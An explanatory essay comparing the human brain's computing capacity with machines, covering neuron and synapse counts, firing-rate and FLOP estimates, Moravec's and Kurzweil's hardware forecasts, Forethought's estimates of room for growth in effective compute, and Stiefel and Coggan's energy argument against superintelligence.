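# Matching the Human Brain's Computing Capacity, and Whether Energy, Size and Architecture Limit Intelligence

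## What is being compared: neurons, operations, watts and levels of intelligence

The human brain weighs about 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Computers now hold conversations, write software and recognise pictures, but a single chip used for this work draws hundreds of watts. Some researchers think machines can match the brain and go far beyond it, while others think energy and physics will limit any thinking system to somewhere near human-level intelligence.

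People have long tried to measure brains and computers on one scale. In 1958, the mathematician John von Neumann put the brain at about 10¹¹ bits a second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected later estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations a second. Poor measurement cannot explain most of this spread of 31 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because the people who made the estimates were answering different questions.

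### How a neuron works

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It has a cell body, branches called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that sends them. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly in what is called a spike.

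The spike travels down the axon to its many endings. At each ending, the spike lets in calcium, which can make the cell release neurotransmitter molecules into a very thin gap. The molecules cross the gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, causing channels there to open and change that neuron's voltage. This junction is called a synapse.

Some synapses push the next neuron towards firing and others push it away from firing, with different strengths. Neuroscientists describe the size of the push with one number, the synapse's weight. In this simple picture, a neuron adds up the pushes it receives. Suppose a neuron needs a total push of 10 units to fire, and spikes arrive at about the same time at seven synapses that push by +2 and three that push by −2. The total is 8, so the neuron doesn't fire. One more spike at a +2 synapse would have raised the total to 10 and made it fire.

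The weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and much of learning consists of such changes. Artificial neural networks are based on the same scheme, with each unit multiplying its inputs by weights and adding up the results. People therefore often compare one synaptic operation (one signal passing through one synapse) with one multiplication and one addition in a machine.

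The simple picture leaves a lot out. Neurotransmitter release is a matter of chance, and Carlsmith cites a textbook range of below 10% to above 90% for the probability that a spike triggers release at a single site. Neurons also release chemicals that spread widely and affect whole groups of cells, some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours, and the brain's non-neuronal cells may take part in the processing. One of the main differences between estimates of the brain's computing power is how much of this they assume a computer would have to copy.

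### How many neurons, how many synapses, how many spikes

Textbooks used to say that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, but nobody could find a source for that number. The current figure, 86 billion, comes from a method that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped to develop. Researchers dissolve pieces of brain in detergent, which destroys the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. They stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, stain all the nuclei one colour and those from neurons a second colour as well, and count the nuclei in samples under a microscope.

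*Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that the well-known figure of 86 billion neurons is the mean of counts from only four brains, all from men: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the male average (the mean plus or minus 3.182 standard errors) is therefore wide, from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count that Goriely found used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Their mean was 67.3 billion, and the highest of their counts was below the lowest of the men's.

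Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against 1,509 for the men's, and if neuron count rose in proportion to mass, correcting for this would raise the women's mean to 78.6 billion. But mass and neuron count showed no clear relation among the five women, and the second-lightest of their brains had the most neurons. Undetected errors in the method might also explain the gap.

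Two researchers have defended the figure. Lent (2025), whose group counted the five women's brains, stands by it in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* but recommends using it with caution. Christopher von Bartheld, who wrote a history of brain-cell counting with Herculano-Houzel, grants that brains vary a great deal but holds that a rough average is still worth having, in a reply reported by the blog Darwinian Conservatism in *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026). A different technique, which counts cells in sampled slices and keeps the anatomy intact, also gives some support. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* finds that the four-brain results, excluding the cerebellum at the back of the brain, are in line with its own normal range.

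Goriely is right about the statistics, but the dispute matters little for a comparison with computers. The highest estimate, 99 billion neurons, is only 1.6 times the lowest, 61 billion, which is the bottom of the women's interval. The other quantities are uncertain by a factor of ten.

Most estimates give a neuron 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. Some neurons have far more. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives about 30,000 for one pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cerebral cortex. Synapses are hard to count because they are 200 to 500 nanometres across, which makes them visible only under an electron microscope, and because they begin to decay soon after death.

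The second is the firing rate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several well-known estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average of about that. The true average is much lower, and the best evidence is the brain's energy use. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) took an energy budget that other researchers had worked out for rat neurons, scaled it up to the larger human cells, and calculated how many spikes the cortex has enough energy to produce. According to the research group AI Impacts' account of his calculation, the cortex can use about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, each minute to pump ions back to where they were. One spike uses 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, and about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ cortical neurons share the supply. That allows 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or one every six seconds.

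Even when Lennie used a low estimate for the energy each process needs, he got an average firing rate of only 0.94 spikes per second per neuron. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

Electrodes give higher firing rates, up to about 10 spikes a second, but they tend to detect active neurons and miss quiet ones. AI Impacts estimates that they miss about 90% of neurons this way, and that many recorded averages are therefore about ten times too high.

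In *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) use a rougher method to reach about one spike a second. They divide 10 watts, about half of the brain's power, among 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, assuming 10⁻¹⁴ joules for every synapse that a spike reaches. That makes 10¹⁵ synapses in total, the top of the range. With 10¹⁴, the same power would support ten spikes a second. The uncertainties in synapse count and firing rate are therefore linked, because at a fixed power a brain with more synapses has to fire less often. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy evidence and settles on 0.1 to 1 spike a second, rates at which almost every neuron is silent in any given millisecond.

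The brain's mass and power use are better known. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives an average weight of 1,400 grams and a power of 15 to 25 watts. Brain size varies among living people by up to a factor of two, which is also small compared with the uncertainty about synapses.

### Operations, bits, joules and watts

A joule is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is one joule per second. At 20 watts, the brain uses about 1.7 million joules a day, or a little over 400 kilocalories of food.

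A bit is a unit of information, the amount needed to identify which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,024 such possibilities.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers written as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. The V100, a chip that sold for about $10,000 in 2020, does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, so its capacity in FLOP/s means the number of these operations per second that would be enough to do what a brain does.

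FLOP/s is a convenient but incomplete measure of computing capacity, because a processor sits idle when it has no data to work on. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation whose synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the whole anatomy at every time step.

Memory is also where brains and ordinary computers differ most in their build. A computer keeps its data in one place and does its arithmetic in another. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) gives the figures for the H100, a chip that many companies use to run AI models. It has 50 megabytes of fast memory close to the arithmetic units and 80 gigabytes in separate packages beside the processor. A language model with 10 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 10 gigabytes, 200 times what the fast memory holds, so the chip must repeatedly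 move the weights from the larger memory to the arithmetic units as it produces text. At its top rate of 3.3 terabytes a second, reading all the weights once takes about three milliseconds, and moving the data also uses energy.

The brain mostly avoids what engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck, the limit imposed by moving data between memory and processor. Riaz (2026) explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that the strength of a synapse is both stored information and part of the processing, so there is nothing to fetch. One drawback is that a person cannot hold many unrelated conversations at once, while a chip can use one set of weights to answer many unrelated requests.

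### Three meanings of "matching the brain"

Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. Nobody can answer until they know what the bricks are for. "Matching the brain" is unclear in the same way, and three meanings are in common use.

A machine has equal *raw capacity* if it can do as many basic operations per second as the brain, whatever software it runs. It *emulates* the brain if it runs a model of the brain's mechanisms that is detailed enough to reproduce what the brain does. It matches the brain at *tasks* if it gives equally good results, whatever method it uses.

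When a woman recognises a former colleague across a room, her brain passes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes through its synapses each second, by the counts above. If each of these counts as one operation, which is a large assumption, a machine with the same raw capacity does 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. The face has no bearing on this figure, which would be about the same if she were listening to music with her eyes shut.

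The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how detailed the model must be. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 estimates Carlsmith reports, estimated that modeling whole populations of neurons would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, individual spiking neurons 10¹⁸, and single molecules 10⁴³. Most people at a workshop on brain emulation guessed that the necessary level of detail would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, though they were not a neutral sample.

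Besides computing power, an emulation that recognizes the colleague's face would need a map of this woman's synapses, which nobody can make. The most complete map of an adult animal's brain described in Scientific American's *The brain, solved* is a fruit fly's, with 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has some 100 trillion connections. Existing simulations fill the gap with statistics. In *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, the modellers calculate how many synapses should join one population of neurons to another, then assign them at random. Such a model can show realistic patterns of activity, but it doesn't contain any particular person's memories. Even a complete map does not guarantee a working emulation. Researchers have had the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that still no simulation behaved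 like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

Labeling a picture without emulating the brain takes far less computation. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network of the 2010s, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image. One second of the spiking-neuron emulation would take a hundred million times as many.

That comparison favors the network, which only sorts pictures into categories. The woman also judges how far away her colleague is, sees that he looks tired and remembers that she owes him an email, and only part of her brain works on the face. The comparison also leaves out the network's training, which took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much as one use. Even after a generous correction for these differences, doing the task takes far less computation than copying the brain's mechanism.

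The gap may be small for some tasks. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. A machine would need close to the brain's raw capacity to do such tasks, however good its software, but nobody has listed them.

People arguing about whether computers have caught up with the brain often mix these meanings. It may be true both that a machine already outdoes people at a given job and that no machine can simulate a human brain.

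### What a "level of intelligence" can mean

Intelligence has no unit of measurement. IQ scores rank people against one another, so a score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100. When comparing brains with machines, it is more useful to consider separately the range of tasks a system can do, the quality of its results, and its speed.

Carlsmith's sample tasks specify both a standard and a deadline. They include reviewing a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* as well as an average reviewer would, within a week, and earning a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within six hours. We would learn little about a system from being told only that it can review papers, without a standard or a deadline.

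A system can rank high on one of the three and low on another. A pocket calculator is fast and almost never wrong, but its range is tiny. A machine that did everything an ordinary office worker does, no better but a hundred times faster, would surpass people only in speed. Speed can sometimes improve quality, since a fast thinker can check more ideas before a deadline, but it does not help with a problem that the thinker could not solve in any amount of time.

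"The human level" is also ambiguous. It can mean what a typical adult can do, or what the best specialist in each field can do. Carlsmith sets aside a third meaning, a "superbrain" that matches the human peak in every field at once, because no actual brain does this. Superintelligence usually means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

Raw capacity also doesn't determine the level of intelligence. Elephants have bigger brains than people and more neurons, as Darwinian Conservatism notes, but fewer neurons in the cortex. The human cortex has about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, counts differ between individuals by 100% or more. Intelligence also depends on how the neurons connect and what the brain has learned.

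The first remaining question is whether a machine can match the brain's capacity in each of the three senses, and how much energy that would take. The second is whether physical constraints, such as the energy required, the removal of heat and the time signals need to travel, limit how intelligent any brain or machine can be. Showing that a machine can match the brain would not answer the second question, because these constraints might allow intelligence only slightly above the brain's or far above it.

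## The view that machines can match the brain and go far beyond it

Some researchers see the brain as one of many possible designs for a thinking machine, and one that evolved under tight biological limits. Engineers don't face those limits, so on this view they can match the brain and then go far beyond it. The best-known early version was a forecast of when enough computing to match the brain would become affordable, based on how much computing that would take and how quickly computing gets cheaper.

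### Forecasts from the price of hardware

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing capacity by scaling up from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

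This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful processing for its size as the retina does. Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions on each position. Deep Blue's chess play was therefore equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the agreement is only weak support for his estimate.

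Moravec's own estimate had also changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in circuits and got about 10¹², a hundred times less than his later figure. An error of that size would shift the forecast date by less than seven years if computer performance doubled every year, as he thought it was doing by the late 1990s.

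He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Extending the trend, he expected computers suitable for human-like robots to arrive in the 2020s and home computers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil set a higher target in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second if a program only has to reproduce what each region does, and 10¹⁹ if it has to simulate the neurons and their connections. He got the larger figure by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² signals a second and 10³ calculations per signal. That signalling rate is 100 to 1,000 times the average firing rate that Carlsmith settled on.

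Kurzweil gave slightly different dates in different places. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2023 and the power of ten billion brains around 2049. A passage quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?* (2021) predicts the hardware by 2020 and the software around 2030. According to AI Impacts, he also bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to hold a conversation that a judge can't tell from a person's.

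Moravec's price forecast has held up well. When Grace (2015) checked it, a billion FLOP/s cost about $3, against $1 on his curve. In 2026, a data centre using Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs roughly $4 million for each rack of 72 chips, and each chip does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which is 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000. Moravec's forecast of 10¹⁴ instructions a second is about 4.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at Grace's conversion rate. This comparison overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the chips reach full speed only on certain kinds of arithmetic, while Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind.

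Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. If one of his calculations counts as one FLOP, $1,000 in 2026 buys less than 1/200 of the computing power he expected it to buy by 2023. Renting is much more affordable. Four chips, enough for 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, cost $10 to $14 an hour at the rate of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour used in Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026).

Whether the machines themselves arrived on time is harder to judge. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and that its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter uses that term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

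GPT-6 Astra's test results are uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives its score as 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps. Moravec would have expected some of this unevenness. He thought computers would master chess and theorem proving long before movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected them to master by about 2048.

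Kurzweil's dates for brain simulation have proved less accurate. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists his forecast that computers would simulate the entire human brain by 2025, but nobody has come close to emulating one. His bet on the Turing test has three years left.

Both men also based their dates on the cost of the computing power needed to run a mind, but training one has turned out to need far more. Moravec foresaw that companies would train programs on big computers and then copy them onto cheap machines, and he guessed that the big computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the small ones. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If they were Blackwell chips running at the speed above, they could do 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total, which is millions of times Moravec's figure for a brain. Progress has depended at least as much on how much a company can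 spend on one training run as on how much computing power $1,000 buys.

### Why the brain may be far from the limit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom on brain emulation, argue that the human brain had to meet conditions unrelated to thinking well, and that a machine can ignore most of them. Their argument does not depend on dates.

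One of these conditions is speed. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and light travels through an optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second.

The brain's size is also limited. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult has to carry the brain around, but a computer can fill a warehouse.

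Our ancestors also had to find the food to run their brains. According to Infobae, a rack of 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, and cooling and other systems add another 50%. At that rate, 100,000 chips draw about 290 megawatts, as much as 15 million brains.

Moravec adds that machines have an advantage in learning. Every person has to learn to read from scratch, but once one machine has learned something, its owner can copy what it learned to any number of others.

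In *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) attributes the brain's limits to how it evolved and develops. Evolution could only use what cells with a particular metabolism can make. An organism also has to build itself from the inside while staying alive, and its brain has to solve the problems of its environment. Sandberg was responding to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who thought a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts of power.

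Sandberg replied that a machine need not use energy on the same things as the brain. A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour. The person's brain does an enormous amount of processing in that time, but very little of it is sorting. Even when the aim is to copy neurons, a simpler model can save a lot of computation. A standard detailed model of a neuron needs about 1,200 FLOP for each simulated millisecond. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 and may be enough to get the right behaviour.

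If this is right, the brain proves that human-level thinking is possible on 20 watts, but its energy use doesn't set a minimum for machines. Sandberg says other systems might do the same mental tasks with far less energy or far more, and he doesn't think anybody can say which until we understand intelligence better.

The argument is convincing about where the brain's limits came from, since no law of physics restricts a thinking system to the brain's 1.4 kilograms. It is less convincing about how much a machine would gain without those limits, because advantages in speed and size do not simply multiply. The brain makes up for slow neurons by having billions of them work at once, and signals in a bigger machine have to travel further.

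### How much room is left

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, have tried to estimate the size of the gain. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) measure it in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. If a new method needs half as many operations for the same result, effective compute has doubled. They consider how much room remains for better software, better chip technology and more chips, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

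Their estimate for software starts with how much computing a person needs in order to learn. A common estimate is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would match the brain. An adult of about 32 has lived for a billion (10⁹) seconds, so at that rate a lifetime of learning takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. Any error in the brain estimate changes the lifetime figure by the same factor. If matching the brain took 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the lifetime figure would be 10²⁶ FLOP.

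In a comment on *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, Davidson estimated that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that each GPT model up to GPT-4 was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Davidson and colleagues assumed that training computation would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gave them 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6.

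| Training run | FLOP | Human lifetimes of learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 10²¹ | 0.001 |
| GPT-3 | about 10²³ | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| GPT-6, as assumed in 2025 | 10²⁹ | 100,000 |

If a model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP were about as capable as a person, human learning would be 10⁵ times more efficient than the model's training, so software would have at least five orders of magnitude left to gain. Davidson and colleagues argue that software could also learn more efficiently than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and a brain gets very little experience for its size. Evolution also searched blindly and within the limits of biology, so better learning methods than the brain's probably exist. They think these factors add between 4 and 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint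 of 13. Forethought's companion essay, *Three types of intelligence explosion*, adds about 7 to the first 5, for a total of 12.

The estimate for chips is about energy efficiency. Davidson and colleagues say that the best chips do about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and that the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit of information must release, would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹, a little over six orders of magnitude more. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the present kind of chip can improve by only about two orders of magnitude, so the other four need technology that doesn't yet exist in usable form. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow even greater efficiency.

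The last part is the number of chips, which energy also limits. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Davidson and colleagues think this share could rise a hundredfold. They also think solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold, which would mean capturing a large share of the sunlight that reaches the ground. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a gain of about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's whole output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

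If software contributes 12 orders of magnitude, the total is 12 + 6 + 5 = 23 with energy captured on Earth and 32 with all of the Sun's energy. For comparison, Forethought says that effective compute for training has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year.

Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, and their figure for GPT-6's training compute was a guess. A model with that name now exists, and reported details allow a rough check. Infobae says training took 90 to 120 days, though this is unconfirmed. If 100,000 chips each ran at 40% of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for that long, they did about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly the computation in a thousand human lifetimes of learning, but a hundredth of what Davidson and colleagues assumed.

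One reason for the difference is that the trend broke when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion* had warned that OpenAI might give the name GPT-6 to a model that wasn't a full generation ahead. A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP may still happen, since Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that chip supply could allow runs of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of the decade.

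The wrong guess has a limited effect on the estimate. If Astra counts as a match for the best humans, machines learn about 1,000 times less efficiently than people, rather than the 100,000 times Forethought assumed, and the room for improvement in software falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 10. If Astra doesn't count, the first model that does might need more computing than Astra did, and the original figure could turn out to be about right.

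The estimate that efficiency could improve seven orders of magnitude beyond the brain is much less certain. In the discussion of a related paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said he had interviewed people about how large this improvement could be and then asked others to review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should be much wider.

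Taken literally, a saving of 12 orders of magnitude would let a developer train a system at the level of the best humans with 10²⁹ ÷ 10¹² = 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, took a hundred times more. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP in 100 seconds, so a machine would have to learn everything a leading expert knows with that amount of computation. The claim is easier to believe if many of the savings appear only in very large training runs, but interviews can't establish that either.

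A much more cautious version of the estimate still allows effective compute to grow by seven orders of magnitude, or ten million times. Three of the seven come from software, enough to bring Astra's training compute down to the human figure. Two more come from present chip technology, and two from AI using a larger share of today's electricity. This version doesn't assume better learning than the brain's, new kinds of chip or vast solar farms. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that regulation or diminishing returns could stop progress well before effective compute grows that much. The estimate also doesn't cover how much intelligence the extra compute would produce.

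### Hardware without the right software

The standard objection to all these arguments is that a fast computer is useless without the right program. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil acknowledged that many observers expected the hardware to arrive but that the software was more controversial. Moravec reported that many experienced AI researchers laughed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more likely.

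Moravec replied that AI had progressed slowly because of its hardware. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI budgets shrank and were split among more groups, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. On his scale, that is barely enough for an insect. He concluded that researchers had spent thirty years looking for the right software on machines that were not powerful enough to run it.

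He also noticed that faster computers reduced the amount of software people had to write. Programs that read printed text relied on rules written by hand at 10 million instructions a second, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 million. This observation has turned out to be the strongest part of his reply. Developers of today's leading models write the learning procedure, and training produces most of what the model can do. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* describes a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that AI is "grown, more than designed".

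Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. He thought that scanning and modelling would improve exponentially, and that engineers would copy the brain's methods region by region. He was closer to right about when capable software would arrive than about how it would be developed. Artificial neural networks borrow a basic idea from neurons, but the developers of language models did not need to understand how the brain's regions work.

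Some people who hold this view think a delay in software could make the eventual change more abrupt. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* raises the possibility that someone discovers the missing method only after the computing power to run a human-level mind has become cheap and plentiful. The first such system could then be copied many times almost at once.

The objection is still a serious one. If the estimates above are right, Astra's training used about a thousand times as much computing as a human lifetime of learning, so today's learning methods are probably far less efficient than the brain's. Small changes in software can also make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. Business Standard reports that the same Astra model scored 62.7% under the standard setup, which clears its reasoning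 after every move, and 99.9% under one that lets it keep that reasoning.

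## The view that energy and physics will hold machines back

Better software can save a lot of computing, but every computation still needs energy and hardware. Some researchers think these needs will hold machines near the human level or well short of it. Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, base their argument on the power it takes to simulate a brain. Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, bases his on the design of chips. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, bases his on the brain, which he thinks is already close to the best that ordinary hardware can do.

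These arguments also differ in how strong a limit they support. Some things, such as perpetual motion, are impossible for any machine. Flying a full airliner across the Atlantic on batteries is impossible only with present batteries. Sending people to the Moon is possible but expensive. The distinction matters because an obstacle of cost shrinks whenever somebody finds more money or a cheaper method.

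### The power needed to simulate a brain

Stiefel and Coggan put their case into one formula, which they call the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

- E(brain) is the power of one human brain. They use 12 watts, a little over half the usual figure.
- f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. They use 2.7 × 10¹³.
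- G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match. They use 8 billion, roughly everyone alive.
- s is how many times better than those people the machine has to be. They use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours and people often say a superintelligence would stand to us as we stand to apes.

Multiplying these gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. They also work out a much easier case, in which the machine only has to beat one person, so G is 1. That machine would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, which they put at 1.2 × 10¹² watts.

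The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons (they round to 10¹¹), so the same method would take 2.7 gigawatts. Dividing by the brain's 12 watts, they get a ratio of 9 × 10⁸. The simulation also needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity, so they multiply by another 30,000, which brings f to 2.7 × 10¹³.

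The paper makes a division error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, so f is four times too high on the paper's own figures. Correcting it lowers the power needed in the easier case to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is still 200 times American capacity, so the obstacle to building a superintelligence remains.

The choice of G matters more, since it adds ten orders of magnitude. Stiefel and Coggan include it because human achievements come from societies rather than single brains. That's a fair point about achievements, but they accept that ten people working together don't produce exactly ten times the output of one, and most of the eight billion people are not working on the same problem. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person without being more intelligent than everyone combined.

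The argument therefore depends on f, and they have a serious case for it. They agree that a machine doesn't have to copy a neuron's electrical pulses, but they insist that it has to do the same amount of computation, whatever its parts are made of. A single neuron responds to its inputs in complicated ways, and the chemistry inside the cell also processes information, so they think networks of very simple artificial neurons "will certainly not suffice". They think their f is too low, because the Blue Brain simulation left out much of this chemistry and the brain spends part of its 12 watts on upkeep. Machine success at chess or at writing text doesn't change their view, since they count a machine as equally intelligent only if it does equally complex computation.

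f measures the energy needed to simulate a brain on a computer, but the equation requires the energy needed to do what a brain does. The two can differ enormously, as the reverse comparison shows. A person takes about a minute to multiply two long numbers on paper, and in that time a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules. A current AI data centre does about 10¹² multiplications per joule, cooling included. By this measure the data centre is 10¹⁵ times more efficient than the brain, but that does not show that brains are impossible.

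Stiefel and Coggan argue by analogy that although a car differs from an ox, pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work with either. This is true of carts because physics defines work as force times distance, but nobody has found a corresponding quantity for reviewing a scientific paper or planning a journey. Engineers also developed the car without simulating an ox, so building an intelligent machine may not require simulating a brain.

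*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a machine needs. This seems the better starting point, because a machine can use the brain's method or a more efficient one, if one exists. The Erasi equation gives a minimum only if no more efficient method exists.

They do invite readers to put other values into their equation. The table below does this for the easier case, with G at 1 and s at 3. The Blue Brain figures imply about 4 × 10²³ FLOP for one second of a human brain's activity. The other two rates are 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the estimate for simulating individual spiking neurons, and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the common estimate for matching the brain.

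| What the machine computes | Hardware | f | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain's level of detail | Blue Brain's computer | 7 × 10¹² | 240 terawatts |
| Blue Brain's level of detail | 2026 chips, 10¹² FLOP per joule | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 terawatts |
| Spiking neurons, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2026 chips | 80,000 | 3 megawatts |
| Matching the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2026 chips | 80 | 3 kilowatts |

Chips rarely reach their rated speed, and detailed simulations use more precise arithmetic than the rating assumes, so the lower three rows could easily be ten times too low. But that error is small compared with the range of the estimates, which run from about what an electric kettle uses to 200 times the generating capacity of the United States. Nobody can use the equation to judge whether superintelligence is possible without knowing which row applies.

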